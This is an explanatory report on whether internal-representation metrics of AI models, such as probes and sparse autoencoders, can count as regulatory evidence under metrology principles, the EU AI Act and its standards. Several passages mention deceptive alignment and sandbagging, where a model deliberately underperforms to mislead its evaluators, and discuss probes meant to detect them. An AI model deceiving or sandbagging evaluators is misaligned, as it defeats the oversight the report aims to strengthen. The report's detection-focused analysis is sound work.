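# What it would take for measurements of AI models' internal representations to count as regulatory evidence

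## Measurements inside AI models, and what measurement science asks of them

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. To produce each token, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. For about a decade, researchers have studied such numbers to find out what information a network holds about the text it is processing. Some of their findings bear on safety. For example, a score computed from inside a model may separate statements the model represents as true from those it represents as false, even when the wording doesn't show which are which. Such a score is an internal-representation metric, or internal metric, meaning a number that is derived from a model's activations or weights rather than its outputs and that someone offers as a measure of a safety-relevant property.

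Internal measurements appeal to regulators because tests of behaviour cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, identifies deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims, as a failure that standard behavioural safeguards do not reliably stop. An internal metric might reveal it. But a regulator, a court or a conformity assessor (a body that checks products against legal requirements) would want to know things that a research paper can leave open, such as what quantity the metric measures and whether another laboratory would get the same result. Metrology, the science of measurement, has a vocabulary for those questions, but AI research has mostly not used it. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) finds "little in the way of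 metrology" in AI evaluation and likens the field to a wild west of results that nobody can compare.

### What researchers can read

Most current language models are transformers. For every token, a transformer keeps a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ usually runs to several thousand, and passes the list up through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to it. If $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$, then

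$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

The attention term brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP term (for multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer) transforms the information already at the token's position. The layer adds both terms to a running total called the residual stream. The numbers in the residual stream, like other values computed at intermediate layers, are called activations. Activations change with the input, whereas the weights are set during training and then stay fixed.

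A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as "this statement is false", from activations. To build one, researchers label a set of statements, run the model over them, save the activations at a chosen layer and token, and fit the classifier to the labels. The simplest kind is linear. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of deception detection, has this one as its baseline:

$$P(y=1\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

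Here $y=1$ means that the property (in that study, deception) is present, $w$ holds one learned weight for each activation, and $b$ is a learned offset. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

Suppose a toy model has only two activations per token, and training the probe has produced $w=(1.5,\ 0.5)$ and $b=-1$. For a statement with activations $h=(2,\ -1)$, $w\cdot h = 3 - 0.5 = 2.5$. Adding $b$ gives 1.5, so the score is $\sigma(1.5)\approx 0.82$. The probe flags the statement if the threshold is 0.5 but does not flag it if the threshold is 0.9. The equation $w\cdot h+b=0$ defines a line across the plane of possible activations, and the score depends on which side of the line a statement falls and how far from it. A real probe works the same way in thousands of dimensions.

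The formula doesn't specify the layer, the token, the scaling, the training data or the type of classifier. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage and deception, uses linear probes that read six layers between 30% and 90% of the way up the model. It divides each layer's activations by a fixed scale calculated from 512 training examples and fits each layer separately, without changing the language model. A variant in the same paper replaces $w\cdot h$ with a small neural network. *Beyond Liars' Bench* also includes a "mass-mean" probe, which needs no fitting because its direction is the difference between the two classes' average activations, and a probe that reads the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether its last answer was deceptive. All of these probes are reasonable, but they may give different scores for the same statement, so "the probe's score"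 is a definite quantity only once those details have been specified.

Researchers usually judge a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. If three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest statements score 0.6 and 0.2, the lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest statement, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, so halving every score would not change it, but a threshold of 0.5 would then miss every lie.

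A good AUROC shows that information can be extracted from a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Early probing studies recovered syntactic categories and even sentence length from activations. To support a claim about mechanism, Barez and colleagues also want an intervention that changes the activations and tests whether the model's behaviour changes.

Probes find only what their makers labelled in advance. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work without labels. They answer a difficulty with reading single neurons, many of which respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. An SAE is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite the activations of the first as a combination of a few features out of a large learned dictionary. In its basic form it computes

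$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d f+b_d$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training keeps the rebuilt $\hat h$ close to the original $h$ while pushing most entries of $f$ to zero. Each entry of $f$ says how strongly one feature is active. A person, or another AI model, then looks at the texts that activate a feature and gives it a name such as "flattery". The name is an interpretation, and it comes after the fact. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "feature" for structures that both predict a concept and causally affect its expression, and they add a caution about uniqueness. Researchers have found a direction in activation space that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but other structures that matter for refusal may exist alongside it.

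Unlike probes and SAE features, which describe content, circuits describe computation. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. One much-studied behaviour is finishing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Researchers look for a small set of components that suffices for the task, and judge the circuit successful if it recovers the full model's performance on a set of such sentences. The share of performance recovered is itself an internal metric. Most discovery methods explain the choice of a single token, not behaviour that unfolds over a whole conversation.

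Regulators mostly deal with products, so they would probably want a score for a whole model. Such a score usually pools many readings, such as the share of 10,000 test conversations in which a probe passes its threshold, or the average activity of an SAE feature. AUROC measures how well a probe performs on one model and one dataset, though it is easy to mistake for a score of the model itself. It does not depend on how common the positive cases are, so probes could have an AUROC of 0.95 both on a model that lies in 1% of conversations and on a model that lies in half of them.

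### The vocabulary of metrology, on a shop scale

The standard terms come from the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012), which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) shares with seven other bodies through the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). The 2012 text is the third edition. The ballot on the draft of the fourth, ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, opened on 21 April 2026. A greengrocer's scale illustrates the six terms that matter most here. Someone puts a bag of apples on it, and the display shows 1,254 g.

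The measurand is the "quantity intended to be measured". On the scale, it is the mass of the apples. The scale responds to the force of the apples on the pan, which also depends on local gravity, and gravity differs by about half a percent between the equator and the poles. According to a note in JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.3 measurand*, the quantity an instrument measures may differ from the intended one, and a correction can often account for the difference. A vague definition is harder to correct for. If buyer and seller have not agreed whether leaves and rinsing water count, the mass is uncertain by at least the weight of the leaves and water, however good the scale is. The OIML vocabulary calls this definitional uncertainty and treats it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that measurand.

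Calibration has two steps. First, an inspector puts reference weights of 500 g, 1,000 g and 2,000 g on the scale and finds that it reads 4 g too high each time. This establishes a relation between the known masses and the readings, each of which has an uncertainty. The inspector then uses that relation to turn a reading into a result, so 1,254 g on the display becomes 1,250 g of apples. Metrologists distinguish calibration from adjustment, which is turning a screw until the display shows the right number.

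The inspector's weights also have to be calibrated. A laboratory compares them with more accurate weights, another laboratory compares those with even more accurate ones, and so on up to a national standard. The result of 1,250 g has metrological traceability if this chain of comparisons is unbroken and documented, and each comparison contributes to the measurement uncertainty. Traceability is a property of the result, not the scale, so owning good equipment isn't enough to establish it. Under the traceability policy of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, other organisations have to establish the traceability of their own results. The vocabulary also allows a measurement procedure or a measurement standard to serve as the reference instead of a unit such as the kilogram, which matters for internal metrics because they have no unit.

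Measurement uncertainty is a stated spread of values that could reasonably belong to the measurand, given the information used. Suppose repeated weighings of the same bag scatter with a standard deviation of 1 g, and the certificate for the reference weights gives a standard uncertainty of 0.5 g. If the two are independent, they combine to $\sqrt{1^2+0.5^2}\approx 1.1$ g. Metrologists often double this figure to get an interval that covers the true value about 95% of the time, which gives 1,250 g ± 2.2 g. The uncertainty from scatter is evaluated statistically (Type A), and the uncertainty from the certificate is evaluated from other information (Type B). A proper statement of uncertainty includes both.

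Metrologists disagree about how to define uncertainty. The minutes of the JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) describe a proposal to redefine it as "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". Two-thirds of the roughly 450 people who gave an opinion at a webinar were in favour, but the working groups could not agree. The draft fourth edition keeps the old definition, under which uncertainty is a number.

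Repeatability is the agreement between results when the same person weighs the same bag several times within a short period, on the same scale, by the same procedure and in the same place. Reproducibility is the agreement between results when other people weigh the bag in other shops on other scales. If the other shops' results differ by 10 g after their own corrections, the greengrocer's ± 2.2 g is in doubt. Either somebody understated an uncertainty, or the apples changed on the way, perhaps by drying out.

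An internal metric fits some of these terms better than others. Repeatability is easy to achieve, because the same probe gives the same score every time it is run on the same stored activations. Variation enters earlier, when the model writes a new reply. Methods that use a language model to judge text are less repeatable. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a paper on testing models for particular applications, reports that a judge graded identical material twice and scored the relevance of the answers at 0.4923 and 0.4111. Reproducibility is harder for a probe, because another analyst would train another probe, and agreement between the two can't be assumed.

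The measurand is also a problem, because the probe computes $w\cdot h+b$ exactly, but people want to measure something like deception. Perrier expects metrology proper to suit hardware signals, and thinks that measuring behaviour such as scheming will have more in common with psychometrics, where researchers infer traits like extraversion from test answers. Internal metrics fall between the two, because researchers can read the activations directly but must infer the property behind them.

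"Calibration" means different things in machine learning and metrology. In machine learning, a probe is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the statements it scores at 0.8 are lies. This property is useful and can be checked against labels. Calibration in metrology requires reference standards with stated uncertainties, and a set of labels is not yet such a standard. The 0.82 from the toy example is the reading, not a measurement uncertainty, and would need its own uncertainty.

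A probe's verdict on a single conversation may not count as a measurement at all. The OIML vocabulary's definition of measurement excludes nominal properties, which have no magnitude, such as the colour of a paint sample. "Deceptive or not" seems to be a nominal property. Counting is a form of measurement, however, so the share of conversations that a probe flags does qualify. The draft fourth edition covers nominal properties in more detail than the third and draws on work in clinical laboratories, which face the same problem. The JCGM's working group on uncertainty held a workshop on AI in November 2025 and concluded that uncertainty matters in AI classification too, and that the measurement and AI communities lack a shared terminology.

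### Two meanings of traceability

The worst clash of terms is over "traceability", because AI law uses the word often and usually means record-keeping. The EU AI Act's *Article 12*, which will apply from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system, requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically "to ensure a level of traceability" of how they function. *Recital 71*, in the Act's preamble, refers to records, technical documentation and logs that let others check compliance and monitor a system in use. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, such logs tend to hold inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors.

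All of that concerns the history of a system, whereas metrological traceability concerns how a result relates to a reference. A provider could log every probe score with the prompt, the time and the exact model version, so that anyone could reconstruct what happened on a given day. The log would still not show whether a score of 0.82 means the same thing in another laboratory. Nor does traceability depend on such a log, since a shop's scale can give results that trace back to the kilogram even if the shop keeps no sales records.

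The metrology vocabulary warns that people also use "traceability" for the history of a sample, a document or an instrument, and recommends the full term, "metrological traceability", wherever there is a risk of confusion. CEOS's *Traceability*, a reference page for people who work with satellite data, gives both definitions, one after the other. The two meanings are easy to confuse. Duncan's *How National Metrology Institutes build confidence in AI*, a blog post from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, begins with the difficulty of showing where an AI system's data came from, and offers as a remedy the institutes' skill in tracing measurements to a primary standard. That skill may well help, but it is a skill in calibration, and showing where data came from depends on keeping records.

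Metrological traceability requires a documented chain of calibrations, so good logs are a start. But according to the metrology vocabulary, even a complete chain doesn't guarantee that the uncertainty is small enough for the purpose or that there are no mistakes.

### Three uses of a measurement

How much of this an internal metric needs depends on its intended use. In metrology, a target uncertainty is the largest uncertainty that the intended use can tolerate, and validation means checking that the requirements a method meets are adequate for that use. The vocabulary's example is a method for measuring nitrogen in water, which may need a separate validation before anyone uses it on human blood serum. Similarly, a probe that works on false trivia needs fresh validation before anyone relies on it to find sabotage in computer code. Three uses of internal metrics are worth separating, each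 with stricter requirements than the one before.

The least demanding use is as a research signal. For example, a safety team runs a probe over a million conversations and reads the thousand with the highest scores. If the probe ranks them badly, the team wastes some time and misses some cases it would probably have missed anyway. A decent AUROC on similar data is enough to justify this use without a calibration chain.

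A provider might also put the result into a technical file, the documentation that shows an assessor how a product meets its legal requirements. Suppose the provider reports that a probe flagged 90 of 10,000 test conversations. The assessor was not there when the team chose the layer and the threshold, so the provider has to document how the team made those choices, what the probe is supposed to detect, how often it errs, what data it has been checked on and how uncertain the result is. The probe result is still one item among several, and an assessor who finds it weak can give it less weight and examine the behavioural tests more closely.

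In a pass-or-fail test, no other evidence can compensate for an unreliable number. If a model could go on sale only when the probe flagged fewer than 1% of conversations, the model above, at 0.90%, would seem to pass. But with 10,000 conversations, the standard error from sampling alone is $\sqrt{0.009\times 0.991/10{,}000}\approx 0.09$ percentage points. Two standard errors either side of 0.90% gives a range from about 0.71% to 1.09%, which includes the limit. Somebody has to decide in advance whether such a result passes. Testing laboratories call this a decision rule, and ILAC, the international body for laboratory accreditation, planned to publish revised guidance on such rules by the end of 2026.

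Testing more conversations would narrow the range, which reflects only the chance involved in sampling them, but it would not resolve disagreements between laboratories. If a second laboratory trained its own probe with equal care and that probe flagged 1.3% of the same conversations, the model would pass or fail depending on who tested it. A provider refused on the higher figure would have good grounds to object. A regulator enforcing the 1% limit would also have to be able to show that models above it behave worse than models below it.

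## How EU law and its harmonised standards treat a measurement as evidence

EU law sets limits like that 1% for shop scales, but not for any property of an AI model. Directive 2014/31/EU fixes the largest error allowed at each load, and the greengrocer's scale, which read 4 g too high on a display marked in grams, would fail. The AI Act sets broader requirements, such as an "appropriate level of accuracy". The provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) must show that the system meets them. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail.

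The Act regulates high-risk AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately. High-risk systems include tools for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification, and safety components of products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. General-purpose models, such as large language models, have their own chapter and a voluntary code of practice. Researchers develop internal metrics mostly for language models, but the harmonised standards now in preparation are for high-risk systems. Internal metrics can still matter for high-risk systems because many of them are built around a language model.

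Suppose a company sells a tool, built on a language model, that ranks job applicants and writes a short reason for each ranking. The company uses a probe to detect reasons that the model represents as false, and the probe flags 90 reasons in 10,000 test rankings.

### From a requirement to a presumption

Articles 9 to 15 set the requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 9 comes closest to a pass-or-fail test. It requires providers to test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The recruitment company could name its probe as the metric and 1% as the threshold, as long as it did so before the test. The article does not restrict metrics to a system's outputs or require the company to show that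 another laboratory would also have got 0.90%.

The European Commission then asks the European standards bodies to turn the requirements into technical specifications. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) is the current request to CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation. It lists ten areas of work. Where applicable, the standards are to include testing methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". The strongest wording on measurement is in the part on accuracy, under which providers will have to "select, declare, and reliably measure and validate the effectiveness of accuracy metrics".

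In the request, though, "accuracy" means a system's capability to perform the task its makers designed it for. A probe for false reasons would count only if giving true reasons is part of that task. One could argue that it is for a recruitment tool, but much less easily for a tool that sorts X-ray images.

The standards must also take account of the state of the art, which, according to the request, "does not necessarily imply the latest scientific research still in an experimental stage". Most internal metrics are at that stage. The word "necessarily" allows the drafters to include one, but it would be hard to fault them for including none. The request contains nothing on measurement uncertainty, calibration or comparisons between laboratories. However, it requires the drafters to build on international terminology as much as possible, so they could adopt the vocabulary of metrology.

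Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, drafts the standards. Its experts from industry, academia and civil society join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but don't draft. According to adamleonsmith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, 17 organisations with partner or liaison status, including the European Trade Union Confederation, can also comment on drafts. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) nevertheless reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called on the Commission to ensure more transparency in this work. If a standard ever prescribes a metric or a threshold, people outside the committee will want to know who argued for it and on what evidence.

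Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the Commission reviews its substance. If the review is favourable, the Commission adopts a decision that cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The standard gives a presumption of conformity only after this citation, and only for the requirements it covers. Each harmonised standard has an Annex Z, which matches its clauses to the provisions of the Act and lists the requirements the standard does not cover.

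The European Commission explains that the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who have to disprove conformity. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, it said more strongly that manufacturers relying on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". The two descriptions are compatible if "deemed" allows proof to the contrary. According to the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, the presumption applies to AI systems developed in accordance with the standards. It therefore concerns the system and doesn't mean that any particular measurement is correct.

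This shift in the burden of proof means that a regulator needs a better-founded internal metric to overturn a presumption of conformity than a provider needs as supporting evidence in a technical file. Suppose a cited standard one day prescribes a behavioural test for recruitment tools, and the company's tool passes it. A market surveillance authority, the public body that polices products on sale, then trains its own probe, which flags 3% of the tool's reasons as false. The authority has to prove that the tool does not conform, and the company will question the probe's training data, threshold and error rate.

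Standards also differ in how much they support a measurement. The Commission's request allows specifications based on technology, methodology or process. If a standard sets a test method and a limit, a result obtained by that method carries real weight. Other standards may require the provider to choose a suitable metric and justify the choice. Providers who follow that process get the presumption of conformity, but the process does not make the resulting number more reliable.

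### Who checks the result, and what happens without a standard

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a system meets the requirements. For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, the provider carries it out alone. It reviews its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system. Nobody outside the provider has to look at the probe result before the system goes on sale, though an authority may ask for the documentation later, for example after a complaint.

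The provider of a biometric system can choose between self-assessment and a notified body if it has applied cited standards in full or can rely on common specifications, a substitute that the Commission can write itself. Otherwise, it must go to a notified body, which is an outside organisation that a member state has designated to assess products.

Products such as medical devices follow the assessment procedure in their own legislation, and the AI requirements become part of that assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the Act, confirms that manufacturers can still avoid a third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards where that legislation allows it. But they may do so only if the standards or common specifications they have applied cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and no set of standards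 does yet.

A notified body would probably scrutinise an internal metric more closely than anyone else. Under Annex VII of the Act, it can require further evidence or tests from the provider, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if it is not satisfied with the provider's. To repeat a probe measurement, it would need access to the model and people who know how to do it, which it may lack.

If the Commission has cited no standard for a requirement, the requirement still applies, but the provider cannot rely on a presumption of conformity. Annex IV, which sets out the contents of the technical documentation, then calls for a detailed description of the solutions the provider adopted instead. The recruitment company would have to argue from its own evidence that the tool meets each requirement, which involves more work and legal risk than following a standard. This may also be the best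 opportunity to use an unusual measurement, since an assessor has no official method to prefer.

Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as cited standards. A provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission may adopt them when a standard is late or inadequate, but it should first consider whether technical complexity caused the delay, according to a recital in the Act (Springlex, 2024). Methods for measuring AI models are likely to be complex, so the Commission has a reason to wait for the standards committee instead of writing its own measurement method.

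### The standards as of December 2026

EN 18286, on quality management, was apparently the only AI Act standard the Commission had cited by early December 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

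CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a standard for defining, implementing and maintaining a quality management system in any sector. Quality management concerns how an organisation works, for example who approves a test plan and where the results are kept. This is useful for an internal metric because an assessor would want to know when the company chose its threshold and who signed the report. However, good quality management would not show that a probe detects false reasons. The Commission's request also gives this standard a large role in covering the Act's rules on technical documentation, which have no standard of their own.

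Article 40 of the Act gives the presumption of conformity for the requirements in Section 2 of its chapter on high-risk systems, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Section 3. The 2026 amendment added a passage to Article 40 that refers to a presumption for both sections, which suggests that the legislators expect standards to work for Section 3 as well. A court may have to decide how much protection EN 18286 gives a provider in a dispute over Article 17, which covers quality management.

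The other main standards were still drafts in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal. The prefix "pr" marks a draft. The table's last column is an interpretation based on the standards' subjects.

| Standard | Subject | Status | Where an internal metric might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited October 2026 | Approval and documentation of tests |
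| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, July 2026 | Metrics and thresholds chosen before testing |
| prEN 18229 | Trustworthiness framework: logging, transparency, human oversight | Draft, July 2026 | Logged scores, warnings to users |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluation of computer vision systems | Draft, July 2026 | Little for language models |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, July 2026 | Detection of manipulated inputs |
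| prEN 18283 | Bias | Draft, July 2026 | Signs that a model uses a protected trait |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Draft, July 2026 | Data used to train and test a probe |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Draft, July 2026 | How an assessor examines the evidence |

Sources disagree on how prEN 18229 is divided. Portail Qualité's July list has three parts, with logging in Part 1, transparency in Part 2 and human oversight in Part 3. Earlier descriptions have two parts, with all three of those subjects in Part 1 and accuracy and robustness in Part 2. The July list is more recent, but CEN-CENELEC keeps the authoritative work programme. Until the parts are published, it is safer to cite them by subject than by number.

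The renumbering matters because accuracy and robustness are the subjects closest to measurement, and the Luxembourg list shows no general European standard for either. The list covers only major projects, so one may be under way elsewhere among the committee's 35 projects. The list also includes international drafts on evaluating language-processing systems (ISO/IEC 23282), measuring the performance of classifiers (ISO/IEC 4213) and testing AI (the ISO/IEC 42119 series). JTC 21 could adopt any of these, but under the request an international standard can support the Act only if it is compatible with the Act's purpose and definitions. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known standard on managing AI, did not fit, so the Commission asked for a European standard on quality management.

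The high-risk rules will start late, partly because the standards are delayed. The rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's amendment moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) likewise gives 2028 as the year the Act will take full effect. For machinery, the Commission will instead write AI requirements into the machinery law itself. Systems already on the market on the relevant date stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in 2027 and never changes significantly might therefore never need the file described here.

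CEN and CENELEC missed the request's deadline of 31 August 2025 for every standard in the table, and the request expires on 28 February 2027. The Commission replaced an earlier request, partly because of delays, and could replace this one too. In a new request, it could also ask for something the current one lacks, such as a statement of uncertainty with each declared metric.

### Articles an internal metric could serve

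People interested in AI metrology cite Article 15(2) most readily because it mentions metrology authorities. It covers the technical side of measuring accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", a phrase broad enough to include an internal metric. It requires the Commission to work with metrology and benchmarking authorities, among others, and to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies". Providers must declare their accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use under Article 15(3), but Article 15(2) does not require them to calibrate anything or trace a result to a reference. The 2026 amendment postponed the whole section containing Article 15, so the Commission's duty does not formally begin until December 2027.

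Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", its technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The recruitment company could meet part of this requirement with a warning that appears when the probe's score for a written reason is high. The employer would then need to know how often the warning is wrong. If 1% of reasons are false, and the probe catches all of them but also wrongly flags 5% of true reasons, 10,000 rankings would produce 100 correct warnings and 495 mistaken ones. Article 13 doesn't explicitly require those figures, but an employer could hardly use the warning appropriately without them.

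Under Article 86, a rejected job applicant may have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the system played and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most Annex III uses when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer, here the employer, owes the explanation but normally sees only the tool's outputs.

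An applicant would gain little from a list of activations, but an internal measurement could still make the employer's explanation more trustworthy. A language model can write a plausible reason that had no influence on its ranking, and a measurement could test for this. It would have to show what influenced the ranking, which a probe that merely finds information in the activations doesn't do. Article 86 does not require such a test. It concerns the whole decision, in which a person may also have taken part, so in many cases an employer could probably satisfy it by naming the criteria, the weight it gave the tool's ranking and the person who decided.

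### Does Annex IV call for evidence from inside the model?

Some readers see Annex IV as a reason to look inside models. Point 2(b) requires "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the key design choices, what the system is designed to optimise for and "the relevance of the different parameters". Point 2(e) requires an assessment of the technical measures needed to help deployers interpret outputs. In machine learning, parameters are weights, so describing their relevance sounds like describing circuits, and researchers have tried to derive Annex IV statements from circuits.

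The surrounding words make that reading doubtful. Point 2(b) deals with design specifications, which record what the developers decided, whereas interpretability research studies structures that emerged in training without anyone designing them. EU law also uses "parameters" in another sense. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to disclose the "main parameters" of their recommendation systems, meaning the criteria that decide what users see. In that sense, the recruitment company would explain how much weight experience, qualifications and location carry in a ranking.

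The AI Act uses "parameters" to mean weights elsewhere, for instance where it requires providers of general-purpose models to state the number of parameters, so the text doesn't settle whether the word means weights here. But an authority is unlikely to insist on that reading, because every provider would then have to explain the relevance of billions of individual weights, which nobody can do at present.

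Point 2(e) is about outputs and the people who use them. The probe's warning could count as a technical measure that helps an employer interpret a written reason, and the company would then have to assess whether users need it. Internal evidence is therefore relevant to the point but not necessary, because a confidence score or a link to the relevant passage in the application might serve the same purpose.

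Two less-quoted points in the annex suit an internal metric better. Point 2(g) covers validation and testing, including the metrics used to measure accuracy, robustness and compliance with other requirements, as well as test logs and signed and dated reports. Point 4 requires a description of why the performance metrics are appropriate for the system. If the company relied on its probe, it would have to explain there why the score is a suitable measure of false reasons. This is the closest the annex comes to requiring validity, although it sets no standard for how good the explanation must be.

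Under Article 11, as amended in 2026, the documentation must demonstrate compliance and give authorities and notified bodies the information they need to assess it, "in a clear and comprehensive form". It must still contain at least the elements in Annex IV, so a provider may add internal measurements. Small and medium-sized companies, and now somewhat larger ones, may supply the annex's elements in a simplified form, so the least detailed files may come from companies that have never examined the internals of the model they use.

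On the opposite reading, a complete record of inputs, tool calls and human approvals is all an assessor can reasonably want, because it shows what a system did and who was in charge. Such records are well suited to Article 12, on logging, and may supply some of the test logs for point 2(g). Approval records can also support a claim that people actually oversee the system.

A log of the recruitment tool's actions cannot make up a whole Annex IV file, however, because it does not show why the company chose the tool's design, where the training data came from, how accurate the tool is for different groups of applicants or why its metrics are appropriate. A thousand recorded approvals could come from careful reviewers or from ones who click "approve" without reading. Someone has to test which it is, and that test would also belong in the file.

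The records view is partly right, because a provider could complete the file without reading any activations. Design documents, information about data, behavioural tests, a risk assessment and logs would cover every point in the annex on its ordinary reading. An internal metric is therefore optional evidence, worth including when it resolves a question that the other evidence leaves open, such as whether the tool states reasons that its own model represents as false.

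### The international specification on explainability

A provider looking for official guidance on such evidence would probably find ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025. According to its title, it covers "objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability" of machine-learning models and AI systems. It is a technical specification (TS), which ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, publish when a subject is still developing or when agreement on a full standard isn't possible.

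The specification describes methods for explaining models and their results. It relates these methods to what developers, users, policymakers and other groups want from an explanation, and gives guidance on which methods suit which objectives over a system's life. The company could use it to describe its method in recognised terms and to say who the probe's warning is for.

TS 6254 does not cover what an assessor would need for a decision. It sets no maximum error rate for a method and no procedure for comparing two laboratories' results. ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terms, provides the underlying definition of explainability, which is expressing the important factors behind a system's results "in a way that humans can understand". This definition concerns people more than mechanisms, and an explanation can be easy to understand but false. Because the Commission has not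 cited TS 6254, following it gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act's rules on general-purpose models cover the language model underneath the recruitment tool. The strictest of these rules apply to models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires providers of such models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

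No harmonised standard supplies those protocols, and all ten areas of the Commission's request concern high-risk systems. Until there is one, providers may rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission has endorsed. The European Union's amendment says such codes have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. A provider can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the burden of proof does not move to the authorities as it would under a cited standard. Providers that don't sign the Code must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

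The Code's safety and security chapter covers the quality of evidence in more detail than the high-risk rules do. Its Appendix 3 requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result is correct within the test and does not come from a flaw in the method. A deception probe that had learned to recognise the wording of the test prompts would fail this requirement. External validity means that the result is a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A probe trained on models told to play liars would have to work on a model that deceives without being told to.

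Reproducibility has a narrower meaning in the Code than in metrology. In the Code, it means getting consistent results from the same data, code and test conditions, which a metrologist would consider closer to repeatability. Rerunning a probe on stored activations meets this definition almost automatically, so an evaluation could be reproducible in the Code's sense even if a second analyst's probe gave a different result.

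The Code's examples of evaluation methods include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming (adversarial testing), studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, simulations, and model organisms (models deliberately trained to have a known property). Interpretability is not among the examples, but the list is not closed, so a provider may add internal metrics. The Code also mentions transparency into a model's chain of thought, the steps it writes out before answering, as an emerging safety measure. A score based on those steps would not be an internal metric, because they are text the model produces.

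Internal metrics have a more promising role under Appendix 3, which requires providers to use techniques that reduce the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, for example by sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Behavioural tests can miss sandbagging because a model that hides an ability and a model that lacks it can give the same wrong answers. A measurement from inside the model might distinguish the two. A provider that used one would need to show that it detects hidden ability, and could do so first on models trained to sandbag. The Code does not set a minimum detection rate, so two providers could use metrics of very different quality and both argue that they had complied.

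## NIST's measurement work and the gaps it finds in AI evaluation

The EU's texts leave providers a lot of freedom over how they measure. More detailed official guidance comes from NIST, which also maintains the American national standards for mass, length and time. NIST does not regulate AI. Following its AI publications is voluntary and gives no presumption of conformity in Europe, although a provider that must test its model with protocols "reflecting the state of the art" could cite them. For a regulator, they are useful mainly because they show what a metrology institute thinks is wrong with current AI evaluation, most of which looks only at outputs.

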